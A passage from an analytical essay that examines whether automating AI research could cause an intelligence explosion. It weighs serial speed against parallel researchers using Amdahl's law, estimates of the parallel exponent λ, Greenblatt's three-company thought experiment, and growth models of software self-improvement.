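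The lengths of recent training runs also suggest that companies can still use more chips. According to a table from Epoch AI, training took 95 days for GPT-4, 89 for Llama 3.1 405B and 90 for Grok 3. Yet Grok 3, released in 2025, used about 17 times as much computation as GPT-4, released in 2023. Like the users in Gustafson's paper, developers used extra hardware mainly for larger jobs and waited about as long as before.

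Epoch AI analysed 38 leading language models released since 2020 and found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year. It estimates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, because the developer would gain more by waiting for better chips and algorithms. If training time kept growing at that rate, leading runs would reach that length in about 2027, with a 90% range from 2025 to 2029. The length of a run is therefore partly a business decision, and a developer in a hurry could train a smaller model or use more chips.

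### When each attempt takes hours

Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, may be harder to speed up with more chips. The model attempts a task, a program or another model grades the result, and the training program adjusts the weights. Goedecke's *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?* discusses the concern that harder tasks take longer to attempt, which should slow training down.

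If a company makes 1,000 updates and each must wait for a new set of attempts, the waiting adds up to about a week when an attempt takes ten minutes and 333 days when it takes eight hours. More chips can run more attempts at once, which makes each update more reliable, but they don't shorten an attempt. Faster token generation shortens attempts as long as the model spends most of its time generating tokens rather than waiting for tools.

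Developers can avoid some of the waiting by updating the weights before all the attempts have finished, although this means some attempts come from a slightly outdated model. They can also grade the early steps of a task separately. Even so, long tasks make serial speed more valuable in reinforcement learning than in training on existing text.

### Do simulations set the pace of chip design?

Hardware research also involves long computations, because engineers simulate a new chip on existing chips before they build it. In a 2012 online discussion, one participant argued that waiting for these simulations limits how fast hardware can improve, however intelligent the designers are. He compared this with his own work on large software projects, saying that if he thought and wrote code much faster, he would soon be waiting for the computer to compile and test it.

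His opponent replied that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had continued after clock rates stopped rising quickly. If the simulations were long chains of dependent steps that grew with each generation of chips, chip design should have slowed down at that point, so he concluded that the simulations must run in parallel. In that case, Intel could have got ahead of Moore's law by buying more computers, and he doubted that Intel spent enough on computing for computing to be its main limit.

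The first participant agreed that simulators had become parallel, but he thought the waiting time still mattered. He described Moore's law as a shared business plan for the industry. Companies buy enough computing power to stay on schedule, and going faster isn't worth the cost if engineers spend, say, 30% of their time waiting. By Amdahl's law, cutting the other 70% of their time to zero would make such engineers 3.3 times as productive.

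His opponent gave a more generous example. If each year of progress in chips requires a full month of computing, then designers who needed no time to think could finish a year's progress in a month, which is 12 times faster. He called this "pretty fast", though not the sudden takeoff that some people expected.

Whether that limit would last depends on how quickly the simulations grow. If each generation needed the same amount of computing, faster machines would cut the month to two weeks, then to one week, and the speed explosion could continue. But newer chips are more complicated and need more simulation. If that computing doubles whenever computing power does, each generation still takes a month. Progress would then be 12 times as fast as before, but it would not keep accelerating.

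Continued progress after 2004 is good evidence that chip design didn't depend on one ever-longer serial computation. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if the designers became much faster. A delay that matters little when people take a year to do the work could take up nearly all of the time if an AI did the same work in a few days. The 12-fold estimate also leaves out the wait for a factory to make the chips after the design is finished.

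### Does AI 2027 bet against Amdahl's law?

The same argument came up again in a dispute over AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research. In the scenario, a "superhuman AI researcher" can do the best human researcher's job faster, and is cheap enough to run in many copies. This system speeds up AI progress 25-fold, and a more advanced one speeds it up 250-fold.

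A critic argued that these figures amount to a bet against Amdahl's law. AI research includes many activities, and a few that AI does badly could hold up all the rest. For example, many fast AI systems would be of little use if they were poor at choosing which experiments to run. Under Amdahl's law, the whole process can speed up 250-fold only if the work that doesn't get faster took up no more than 0.4% of the original time.

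The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that a superhuman AI researcher is, by definition, at least as good as people at all of these activities. If such systems provided 900 times as much labour as the human researchers, a company could run them as 30 times as many workers, each thinking 30 times as fast. Even an activity that a single worker has to do in sequence would then take a thirtieth of the time. He concluded that Amdahl's law can't limit progress merely because some of the thinking is serial. The limit would have to come from something outside the researchers' control, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments.

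Greenblatt's reply is correct if the AI systems are that capable and that fast, but his case then relies on serial speed. With 900 times as many workers at human speed, an activity that can't be divided would take as long as before. His case also requires very short delays. If thinking became 30 times as fast and experiments and other delays didn't speed up, a 25-fold gain overall would require those delays to take up less than 0.7% of the original time, whereas experiments alone took up 40% of each round in the invented research project.

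The critic then said he mainly meant the period before AI can do everything. Greenblatt concluded that their real disagreement was about how long getting from an excellent AI programmer to a superhuman AI researcher would take. The scenario's estimate was 1.5 to 10 years of human work, which the critic considered unreasonably short. Greenblatt thought the scenario's speed-ups were too high and expected a somewhat slower takeoff.

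Participants in the Georgetown workshop disagreed in a similar way. Some expected AI to take over research tasks one after another, with each speeding up work on the next. Others thought that tasks such as planning a research programme would continue to hold back progress, or that people would keep finding new kinds of work that AI couldn't yet do. Toner and colleagues warn that new evidence may not settle the matter. Rapid automation of coding, for example, could be the start of an acceleration or a sign that AI is finishing the easy tasks and will soon reach the hard ones.

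### More code, but not many more releases

Coding offers some evidence of how much speeding up one stage of AI research affects the final product. Toner and colleagues report that technical staff at leading AI companies use AI heavily for programming. One successful researcher at the workshop said that, on well-chosen tasks, models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. But the overall gain was still unclear, and one well-known study had found that AI slowed programmers down.

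Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied finished software as well as code. They found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads hadn't increased correspondingly.

Amdahl's law offers one explanation. If coding originally took up about 36% of the work on a release, making it 2.8 times as fast and changing nothing else would increase releases by 30%. The rest of the work might be deciding what to build, reviewing code, testing it and fixing problems that users report.

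But the gap could have other causes:

- Programmers may save their work more often, or AI may write longer code for the same result, so that activity rises more than useful output.
- Each release may contain more improvements than before.
- Some of the new code may belong to projects that aren't ready for release yet.
- "Up to 180%" is a maximum, so it may not describe the same programmers as the 30%.
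- Developers may have little reason to release more software if users don't want it, which would also fit the figures for downloads.

If review and testing are holding up releases, better AI could take over that work too, and releases would start to catch up with coding. If the limit is user demand, the result has little bearing on AI laboratories, which can use a better training method as soon as they find it. A more relevant measure for them would be the time from an idea to a tested result, and how much of it researchers spend waiting for experiments.

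## Are many AI researchers worth as much as faster ones?

In the dispute over AI 2027, Greenblatt's case relied on AI workers that think much faster than people. A company that couldn't make its models think faster would have to run more of them. How much it would lose depends on how well research divides among more workers.

### Thirty fast copies or 900 slow ones

A simple model of research, which ignores limits on experiments, is:

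rate of progress ∝ speed × number^λ

Speed is how fast each researcher thinks, and number is how many researchers there are. The parallel exponent, λ (lambda), sets how much the rate of progress rises with the number of researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the number doubles the rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number multiplies the rate by about 1.4, and if λ is 0, adding researchers has no effect on it.

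No such exponent applies to speed. If everyone in a team thinks 30 times as fast and never has to wait for anything else, the team does 30 years of its usual work, including meetings and mistakes, in one calendar year.

Suppose a company replaces each of its researchers with AI copies of equal ability. It can run 30 copies per researcher at 30 times human speed, or 900 copies per researcher at human speed. Either way, the copies do the same total amount of thinking.

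| λ | Speed-up from 30 fast copies | Speed-up from 900 slow copies | Slow copies needed to match the fast ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 59 | 3.9 | 730 million |
| 0.4 | 117 | 15 | 148,000 |
| 0.7 | 324 | 117 | 3,900 |
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |

The slow copies still speed up research a great deal unless λ is very low. But the fast copies are almost eight times as productive as the slow ones if λ is 0.4, and nearly three times as productive if it is 0.7.

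Companies that buy AI services already face a small version of this choice. OpenAI's fast mode for GPT-5.6 Sol offers up to 2.5 times the speed at twice the price per token. At top speed, each fast copy costs five times as much per hour, so the same budget buys a fifth as many. By the formula, the fast copies would make about 30% more progress if λ is 0.4 and about 20% less if it is 0.7. Progress would be equal at a λ of about 0.57.

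### Where λ comes from

The exponent comes from the economics of growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that many models of the time made a prediction that data from industrialised countries contradicted. They implied that an economy with more researchers would grow faster. Jones changed one of these models, by the economist Paul Romer, to fit the data. In simplified form, his equation for new ideas is:

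new ideas per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ

L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing ideas, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if they help and negative if the easiest discoveries have already been made. λ is below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work, as when several companies race to patent the same invention. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect.

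Estimates of λ vary widely. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined the results of earlier studies and found an average of about 0.2. It also found some evidence of publication bias, so the published estimates may not be typical of all those researchers obtained. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research by labour, as the formula above does, and lower in studies of rich countries only.

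Forecasts of AI progress usually assume higher values. Davidson and Houlden (2025) use 0.6 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, but say in a footnote that they know of no good evidence for it. Greenblatt once used 0.4, about the harshest penalty he had heard of, which he thought came from studies of software engineering. Sequeira and Neves found an average of 0.2, half of Greenblatt's figure.

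The disagreement exists partly because λ is hard to separate from φ. Suppose the number of researchers in a field doubles over ten years while the pace of progress stays the same. The new researchers may have duplicated other people's work, which would mean λ is low, or λ may be high and the remaining discoveries may have become harder to make. Davidson and Houlden have the same problem with AI. Their evidence shows how many times software efficiency doubled each time cumulative research doubled, and a low λ fits that figure as well as a high one if they also change their assumption about how quickly ideas become harder to find.

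### Why λ may change with the number of researchers

Even a good estimate of λ might not apply to a company whose number of researchers suddenly grows 900-fold. Economists estimate λ from countries and industries where the number of researchers changed much more gradually and institutions had time to adjust.

To see how λ could fall, suppose 1,000 promising ideas are ready to test, and each research group picks one at random without knowing what the others have picked.

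| Groups | Different ideas tested | λ if the number of groups doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 0.45 |
| 5,000 | 993 | 0.01 |

A hundred groups rarely choose the same idea, so doubling their number nearly doubles the number of ideas tested. But 5,000 groups will already have tested almost every idea, so another 5,000 would add very few. An economist who measured λ with a hundred groups would therefore greatly overestimate the benefit of adding more groups to 5,000.

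A shared list of ideas would prevent the duplication, and 1,000 groups could then test all 1,000. But it wouldn't give the next 4,000 groups anything to do. They would have to wait until the first results suggested new ideas, and only faster groups could produce those results sooner. (The economist Philip Trammell argues that parallel research has a ceiling of this general kind, as the next section describes.)

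Estimates of λ from whole economies could also be too low for a single company. Rival firms keep their work secret and race one another for patents, while a company can tell its researchers what their colleagues are doing. No one knows how much this raises λ, because large companies have coordination problems of their own.

### Does science gain more from time than from people?

Yudkowsky thinks science gains much more from added time than from added people. He points out that some inventions have to follow others, so nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. He notes that Intel spent about 17% of its sales on research, so it could have doubled its research staff, though not easily. Since it didn't, he infers that Intel expected its largest gains to come from discoveries that build on current ones. The researcher Carl Shulman suggested to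 him that Intel might also have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.

Yudkowsky's broader evidence is that the world didn't seem to change more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although the number of scientists had risen enormously. He admits that he knows most fields only from a distance. The problem described above also applies here, since progress could have stayed steady because science became harder as more people joined it.

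Yudkowsky considers that explanation and several others. Scientific discoveries may depend on one another so heavily that extra scientists have little to do. Established scientists may block new ideas until they retire. Organisations may have room for only a few people who feel free to do something important, which would explain why a company of ten can seem as innovative as one of ten thousand. He favours explanations based on problems with human institutions. If those explanations are right, a low λ for human science is weak evidence about AI, and "a single AI scaling onto more hardware" might do much better.

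His example of people working in parallel is a chess game that Garry Kasparov played over the internet in 1999 against a team called the World. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, and a fifth strong player advised it. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

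Yudkowsky estimates that the voters had around 10¹⁸ synapses in total, while the man who beat them had 10¹⁴. He thinks they lost partly because they could communicate only in words. If one player had analysed a position deeply, the team couldn't copy that player's state of mind into a hundred others, have each examine a variation, and merge their findings. It also couldn't copy the best player's skill into the other players.

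Yudkowsky later added the correction that Kasparov had apparently been reading the World's online forum during the game, so he could follow his opponents' thinking but they couldn't follow his. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this substantially weakens the evidence.

The game would have been a poor guide to λ even without the forum. Most of the voters were far weaker than Kasparov, whereas λ is for comparing many researchers with a few faster ones of equal ability. Working together also helped the team, which, according to Yudkowsky, played far better than any of its members could have alone.

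### Three imaginary companies

Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) approach the question from the opposite direction in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, which Greenblatt mainly wrote. They ask how much a company would lose if its researchers were slower and fewer, then use the answer to estimate how much it would gain from faster and more numerous ones. They compare three imaginary companies:

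| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to a leading AI company that has expanded rapidly | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

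NormalCorp is like a future AI company with human staff. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after AI has taken over its research, with 200,000 copies that each think 50 times as fast as a person. AutomatedCorp would actually do its 50 years of thinking in one calendar year, with the same 10 million chips as NormalCorp throughout. The table spreads that year's computing over 50 years to show how little would be available for each year of thought.

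Greenblatt guesses that SlowCorp would achieve at most about a tenth as much in its week as NormalCorp would in a year. He argues that the step up to AutomatedCorp should matter at least as much, so automation should speed up progress at least tenfold. His best guess is about 20-fold. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would do much worse than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp hardly any better, has to explain why the present speed and number of researchers are special.

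He makes the two steps unequal to allow for a falling λ. NormalCorp has five times SlowCorp's staff, and AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's. This roughly corresponds to a λ of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 workers and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000, because 5^0.7 is about 3.1 and 50^0.3 is about 3.2.

With those values, the simple formula gives AutomatedCorp a speed-up of 50 × 3.2, or about 160, before counting the higher quality of its researchers. Almost all of this comes from speed. If its chips could run copies only at human speed, it would need ten million researchers to do the same amount of thinking, 2,500 times as many as NormalCorp has. At a λ of 0.3, these researchers would speed up progress only about tenfold.

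But part of the 50-fold speed doesn't depend on fast chips. Greenblatt's figure includes a factor of three because AI systems can work day and night, and it also allows for better coordination and for handing easy tasks to quicker models. A copy that thinks no faster than a person can still do about three times as many hours of serial work each week.

### How limits on experiments reduce the advantage of speed

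Greenblatt's guess of 20 is much lower than 160 because AutomatedCorp has no more computing for experiments than NormalCorp. Davidson and Houlden put this limit into a formula. They assume that research output depends equally on labour and computing, so that with a fixed amount of computing, progress rises only with the square root of labour:

speed-up = (speed × number^λ)^0.5

For 30 copies per researcher at 30 times human speed, and λ at 0.6, the formula gives a speed-up of 15, or about 230 without the square root. For 900 copies at human speed, it gives 7.7. The 30 fast copies are therefore only twice as productive as the 900 slow ones, compared with nearly four times in the simple model. When experiments hold up the work, faster thinking and more researchers both help less.

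Davidson and Houlden also cite interviews with five AI researchers, who estimated how much 30 copies of each researcher, working at 30 times human speed, would accelerate AI progress. Their answers ranged from twofold to 20-fold, with a geometric mean of about five. If half of AI progress normally comes from better software and half from more computing, software would have to improve ten times as fast to produce a fivefold overall gain on its own. Davidson and Houlden settle on a median estimate of an eightfold speedup for software, with a range from two to 32.

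None of the five had worked with anything like 900 times as much labour, so their answers are closer to intuitions than to measurements. Using the square root also means assuming that extra thinking can make up for scarce experiments without limit, though each gain takes more thinking than the last. That can't be true for choices that only an experiment can settle.

### Would SlowCorp really be so slow?

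Commenters on the three-company comparison questioned whether the step down to SlowCorp is good evidence about the step up. One pointed out that SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s per researcher and wouldn't know how to use them. It couldn't finish an ordinary training run, because those take longer than the week it has. Today's methods developed alongside today's mix of labour and chips, so a company with a very different mix would do badly until it adapted.

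The commenter argued that the fair comparison is with a SlowCorp that had always had few, slow researchers and plenty of chips. Its training runs would be much more parallel, and it would have automated the tuning that researchers now do by hand. It would still progress more slowly than a real company, but the commenter couldn't guess by how much. AutomatedCorp would have less trouble because it would have plenty of labour to adapt its methods.

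This weakens the estimate for SlowCorp more than the one for AutomatedCorp, but the second estimate depends on the first. If a well-adapted SlowCorp would achieve a third as much as NormalCorp instead of a tenth, the same reasoning would give AutomatedCorp a speed-up of at least threefold instead of tenfold.

Greenblatt considers a related objection in the post. If companies already balance their spending on staff and chips, they might lose more from a shortage of labour than they would gain from a surplus. Similarly, a farm with a hundredth of its usual water will grow far less wheat, but a hundred times as much water hardly helps on the same land. He doubts that this matters much, because the computing available for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025 without becoming useless for lack of researchers. He adds that companies can't pay for much faster or better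 employees, so he sees no reason to think that the present quality of labour is especially well balanced with computing.

One commenter replied that total computing may be the wrong measure, because researchers learn most from experiments nearly as large as the leading training runs. The number of those experiments hasn't grown much, the commenter said, because the leading runs have grown too. Greenblatt answered that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments close to that size. He estimated that using a thousandth of the computing for the final training run would set the company back a little over four years of progress in algorithms, which it could soon make up by moving 20 times as fast. The commenter wasn't sure that small models would be informative enough, and doubted that anyone could have developed today's reasoning models through experiments on models the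 size of GPT-2.

Other readers objected that SlowCorp has to use 500 million chips at once for a week, and adding chips doesn't speed up a training run in proportion. Greenblatt had asked readers to ignore this difference and suggested imagining that SlowCorp has the same 10 million chips as NormalCorp, each running 50 times as fast. One reader agreed with this approach but said the original difficulty still affected his intuition. The thought experiment is meant to isolate the effect of labour, but its most striking feature may be a change in serial computing.

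### Do copies duplicate one another's work?

Another commenter thought that 1,000 AI research groups might have the same 20 insights 50 times each, and that the difficulty of managing them would grow faster than their number. He expected a tenfold speed-up instead of a 20-fold one. Greenblatt agreed that the penalty for parallel work could be severe, but replied that AutomatedCorp's researchers are also faster and more capable. Even with a λ of 0.4, having 50 times as many workers is equivalent to a fivefold increase in speed, and the workers' own 50-fold increase in speed is additional. As in the AI 2027 dispute, his reply relies on serial speed.

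AI copies do have some advantages over human teams. A company trains a model once, and every copy has the same skills, whereas each human scientist needs years of education. One copy can also read a long record of experiments, and a hundred others can continue from its stored intermediate results without rereading the record. Sharing context in this way is close to what Yudkowsky said the chess players couldn't do.

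Combining the copies' work is harder. After a hundred copies of one of today's language models have followed different lines of thought, there is no simple way to merge their internal states, so they usually have to write reports for one another, much as people do. Davidson and Houlden suggest that future systems could exchange internal representations directly, and guess that better coordination might be worth a factor of three to ten.

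A company can also prevent some duplication by recording every failed experiment where all its agents can search for it, whereas human researchers often don't write up their failures. Greenblatt expects AI systems to be better than people at reproducing results and more willing to try new ways of organising their own work. But the poor teamwork in the earlier CooperBench tests suggests that models don't automatically benefit from these advantages.

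Shared weights also have a disadvantage. Copies of the same model tend to favor the same ideas and make the same mistakes, as in the earlier experiment where 30 numerical estimates were worth little more than one. A manager can avoid the duplication in the 1,000-ideas example by assigning each copy a different idea, but that doesn't help with ideas that none of the copies would think of or that they would all wrongly reject.

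Greenblatt and Lifland recognise this difficulty but assume that the AI systems in their scenario have overcome it. A commenter doubted that AI systems could, arguing that the hardest research problems require questioning how the problem is framed, which current training methods may not encourage. Greenblatt asked why this would hold back AI more than people if the AI is as good as the best human researchers. He conceded that the first systems to automate AI research might be less flexible than people and make up for it with speed and knowledge.

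A model's blind spot would hold back one fast copy just as it would many slow ones. But a company with many slow workers could run several different models, or have people work alongside them, and benefit from the variety. A fast model could also try different approaches one after another, though only if its training lets it come up with them.

### Why 30,000 agents don't reveal λ

AI companies now run far more agents than they have human researchers. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were running at once on its main internal research platform. Yet its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. These two findings are consistent with almost any value of λ, so they don't show that it is very low.

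Suppose a company with 3,000 human researchers adds 30,000 agents. If each agent does as much as a person, the company has 11 times as many researchers, and a speed-up of less than twofold means that λ is below 0.29. But if each agent does only a twentieth as much, the agents are equivalent to 1,500 people. The workforce has then grown by half, so progress would be only 1.5 times as fast even if λ were 1.

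Nobody outside the company can tell from the number of agents which case is closer to the truth. Some agents may be waiting for a program to finish or for a person to check their work. In the translation of Bun, 64 agents wrote only as much as about 11 copies would have without stopping. Agents may also do mostly routine tasks while people still decide what to study, in which case they haven't replaced whole researchers.

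As the number of agents grows, models also improve, companies buy more chips, and the remaining problems may become harder. Chips that run agents can't run experiments at the same time, so adding agents could slow the experiments. "No sustained doubling" is also compatible with a substantial gain, such as progress that is 50% faster.

A company could measure λ more directly by giving similar research problems to teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 copies of the same model. Each team would need the same amount of computing power for experiments, and every copy would have to run at the same speed. If 100 copies reached a given result 2.5 times as fast as ten did, λ would be about 0.4 over that range. Running another ten copies in a fast mode would show how much speed alone helps, taking into account any time the copies spend waiting for experiments.

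## Does the intelligence explosion argument survive without faster serial hardware?

The version of the argument that depends on ever-faster chips is weak without them. But AIs that do research can also look for better algorithms, which could let the same chips run more AI researchers, or faster or more capable ones. Whether these improvements would keep speeding up further research depends on how quickly research gets harder and how many researchers can usefully work at once.

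### The speed explosion on today's chips

Earlier sections gave three estimates of f, the gain in a designer's thinking speed per doubling of computing power: 1.08 from clock rates, 1.13 from the top speed of one language model on NVIDIA's GPUs, and 1.35 from memory bandwidth. With any of these values, the speed explosion still reaches infinity in theory, though later than in Yudkowsky's version.

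That calculation assumes that every doubling takes two subjective years of work, but chips have become harder to improve. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of transistors took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over about 21 doublings, that means each doubling took roughly 14% more research than the one before. If the work grows by a factor d each time, the doublings take 2, 2(d/f), 2(d/f)² years and so on. The total is finite only if f is greater than d.

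| f | Limit if the work stays the same | Limit if each doubling takes 14% more work |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 years | 4.7 years |
| 1.35 | 7.7 years | 13 years |
| 1.13 | 17 years | none |
| 1.08 | 27 years | none |

The 14% is an increase in the number of researchers, and adding researchers probably helps less than making them faster. If λ is 0.6, having 14% more researchers is equivalent to making them only about 8% faster. An f of 1.13 would then give a limit after about 50 years, and an f of 1.08 would still give none. The argument for a speed explosion therefore works mainly for designers whose thinking speeds up with memory bandwidth, and only if factories need no time to make each new generation of chips.

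By 2013, Yudkowsky's argument no longer relied on faster hardware, but he still expected AI to speed up its own thinking, for example with better algorithms. A high starting speed would also matter, because an AI that thinks 50 times as fast as people would do two subjective years of work in about 15 days. It would keep up that pace even if later chips didn't make it any faster.

Hutter's 2012 paper separates speed from intelligence more sharply. If a simulated society and its surroundings sped up by the same factor, its members would notice only that the outside world seemed to slow down. Each discovery would take them as much thought as before. For their intelligence to explode, they would have to get better at thinking, and Hutter's distinction does not imply that this requires faster chips.

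### Better algorithms on the same chips

In a software intelligence explosion, AI rapidly makes itself smarter by improving its own algorithms, without new chips or data centres. *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, describes this as faster and harder to govern than an explosion that needs new factories.

Suppose a new training method produces an equally capable model with a quarter of the weights. Each token then takes about a quarter of the arithmetic, and the company can use the saving in several ways:

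- It can run four times as many copies at the old speed.
- By Erdil's rule that top speed falls with the square root of model size, it can run twice as many copies, each about twice as fast.
- It can train a larger and abler model for the old running cost.

With λ at 0.6 and no limit on experiments, four times as many copies make research 2.3 times as fast, while twice as many copies at twice the speed make it three times as fast. Software can therefore provide some of the serial speed that hardware no longer provides, although developers can't keep shrinking a model forever without making it less capable.

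### When does the software loop accelerate?

Let A be the quality of AI algorithms and R the amount of research effort. A common model in the economics of growth is:

growth rate of A = g × R^λ / A^β

Here g is the initial growth rate, if A and R both start at 1, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. (It equals 1 − φ in Jones's equation.) Once AI does all the research, doubling the efficiency of its algorithms doubles the number of AI researchers that fit on the same chips. R then rises in step with A:

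growth rate of A = g × A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and if it is smaller, progress slows down. In the long run, the ratio λ/β is the number of times algorithms double in quality each time research effort doubles, so economists can estimate it by comparing how fast algorithms and research effort have grown, without knowing λ and β separately.

Eth and Davidson made this case in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). They estimated the ratio from the history of software progress and considered an explosion a serious possibility.

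The data are inconclusive. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that algorithms at the largest scale become 2.5 to ten times as efficient each year. Staff and computing at leading companies have each roughly tripled every year. If total research effort also tripled, the ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth, both measured in logarithms, is between about 0.8 and 2.1, so it could be below or above 1.

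The condition for a software explosion is also stricter than this comparison suggests, because in the past companies added chips for experiments as well as people. Under Davidson and Houlden's assumption that labour and computing matter equally, doubling labour alone raises research effort only 1.4-fold. The ratio would then have to exceed 2, unless better algorithms also reduced the computing that experiments need.

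### Trammell's ceiling on parallel research

The standard model puts no limit on how fast research can go. With λ at 0.6, a company with 100,000 times as many researchers progresses a thousand times as fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

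In ordinary production, a company that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many robots by doing the same thing twice, but two research teams that do the same work produce only one discovery between them.

Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, which includes everything that helps people or AI systems divide research, coordinate it and combine the results. Useful research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort this technology can absorb. An accurate simulator would raise the limit on useful effort at the robot factory, because engineers could test many changes at once. Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents does something similar for AI research. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes how older technologies (writing, printing and digital networks) let more people contribute in parallel and repeat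 less of one another's work.

Trammell thinks this technology has usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers was the bigger obstacle. If so, we can learn little about the ceiling from past growth. Automation could make the technology the bigger obstacle by increasing the number of researchers much faster than before.

A company could not try every possible model at once, however many chips it had. Even if each weight in a ten-trillion-weight model were a single bit, there would be 2 to the power of ten trillion possible models. Storing them all would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and they use earlier results to decide.

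Trammell distinguishes three cases after full automation:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard model still holds.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technological frontier, progress still explodes, only later.
- If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but doesn't make it keep rising.

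A simplified formula shows how much the ceiling could matter. It is an illustration and not Trammell's own model. Suppose the ceiling limits research from the start and rises with A to the power κ (kappa). Then:

growth rate of A = g × A^(κλ−β)

With λ at 0.6, β at 0.3 and g at 0.5 a year, the results are:

| κ | A after 3 years | A after 6 years | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3 | 2,150 | Infinite after 6.7 years |
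| 0.75 | 5.5 | 54 | Infinite after 13.3 years |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 20 | Steady exponential growth |
| 0.25 | 3.9 | 12 | Growth slows down |

As in Solomonoff's equations, an infinite value only means that the formula stops working before that point. The chosen numbers also favour an explosion, since λ/β is 2, near the top of the range above.

After three years, the fastest case is less than twice as far ahead as the slowest. A company could automate its research and see rapid progress without knowing which case it was in. In this model, the ceiling has little effect on how fast progress looks in the first years, but it determines whether the acceleration lasts.

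### A higher ceiling, or better researchers

Trammell thinks automation could raise the limit on how many can work together, because AI copies can share skills and results more easily than people can. This could be a large one-time increase, after which further gains would again depend on progress in coordination.

Even a one-time jump could have a large effect. If κ is 0.5 and the ceiling starts ten times as high as the company's research effort, the ceiling doesn't matter at first, and progress accelerates as in the standard model. Research effort reaches the ceiling after about five years, when algorithms are 100 times as efficient. From then on they improve about sevenfold a year. Without the jump, they would have improved only 1.65-fold a year throughout. Progress in this example never becomes infinite, but many people would probably still call it an intelligence explosion.

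A company can also improve its researchers instead of adding more. An abler researcher chooses better experiments, and a faster one finishes its thinking sooner. Neither needs extra colleagues to coordinate with. Suppose these gains multiply the rate of progress by A^m. The growth rate becomes:

g × A^(κλ + m − β)

With κ at 0.5, even an m of 0.1 turns steady growth into an explosion, though one that takes 20 years.

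Some evidence suggests that AI ability could improve quickly. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. It measures the benefit of better taste by how much computing it saves, and finds that this benefit doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many AI tests. The AI Futures Model, a forecasting model, had used about eight points per doubling under one forecaster's settings. When the researchers used 4.6 instead, the share of simulations in which better taste alone led to ever-faster progress rose from 51% to 88%.

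The accuracy of those percentages depends on the model and on the assumption that taste improves as fast in real AI research as it does on the test. Choosing well among prepared experiments may be easier than thinking of the right experiment.

Trammell mentions two more advantages of AI researchers. They presumably won't leave to start rival companies, and developers might eventually make them more varied than human teams, though they are much less varied now. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

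### The length of a research cycle

Ability and numbers don't remove the wait before an improvement becomes part of a model that researchers can use. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes this delay in a model that resembles the mathematics of epidemics. His reproduction number is:

ℛ = χ × a / σ

Here *a* is how much an improvement in AI raises research productivity, χ (chi) is the share of that gain that remains after testing and other steps on the way to the next model, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress becomes harder. The effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if ℛ is above 1 and fades if ℛ is below 1.

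Adding researchers or chips can speed up progress without changing ℛ. When ℛ is above 1, they also make the effect grow faster, but only up to a limit set by the length of the cycle, τ (tau):

maximum growth rate = ln ℛ / τ

If ℛ is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement can at most double every six months, or quadruple in a year. With three-month cycles, the effect could grow 16-fold in a year. Serial speed still matters in a software explosion because faster training and testing would shorten the cycle. Companies can shorten it in other ways, such as by updating an existing model instead of training a new one.

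Burtsev adds that ℛ can fall back below 1 if researchers stick to the same general approach, because progress becomes harder as they use up its best opportunities. A new approach could raise it again. Several companies that learn from one another can also keep the process going when none could alone. If each of two identical companies has an ℛ of 0.7 from its own work and gains another 0.4 from the other's, the combined value is 1.1.

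### Tasks that AI can't yet do

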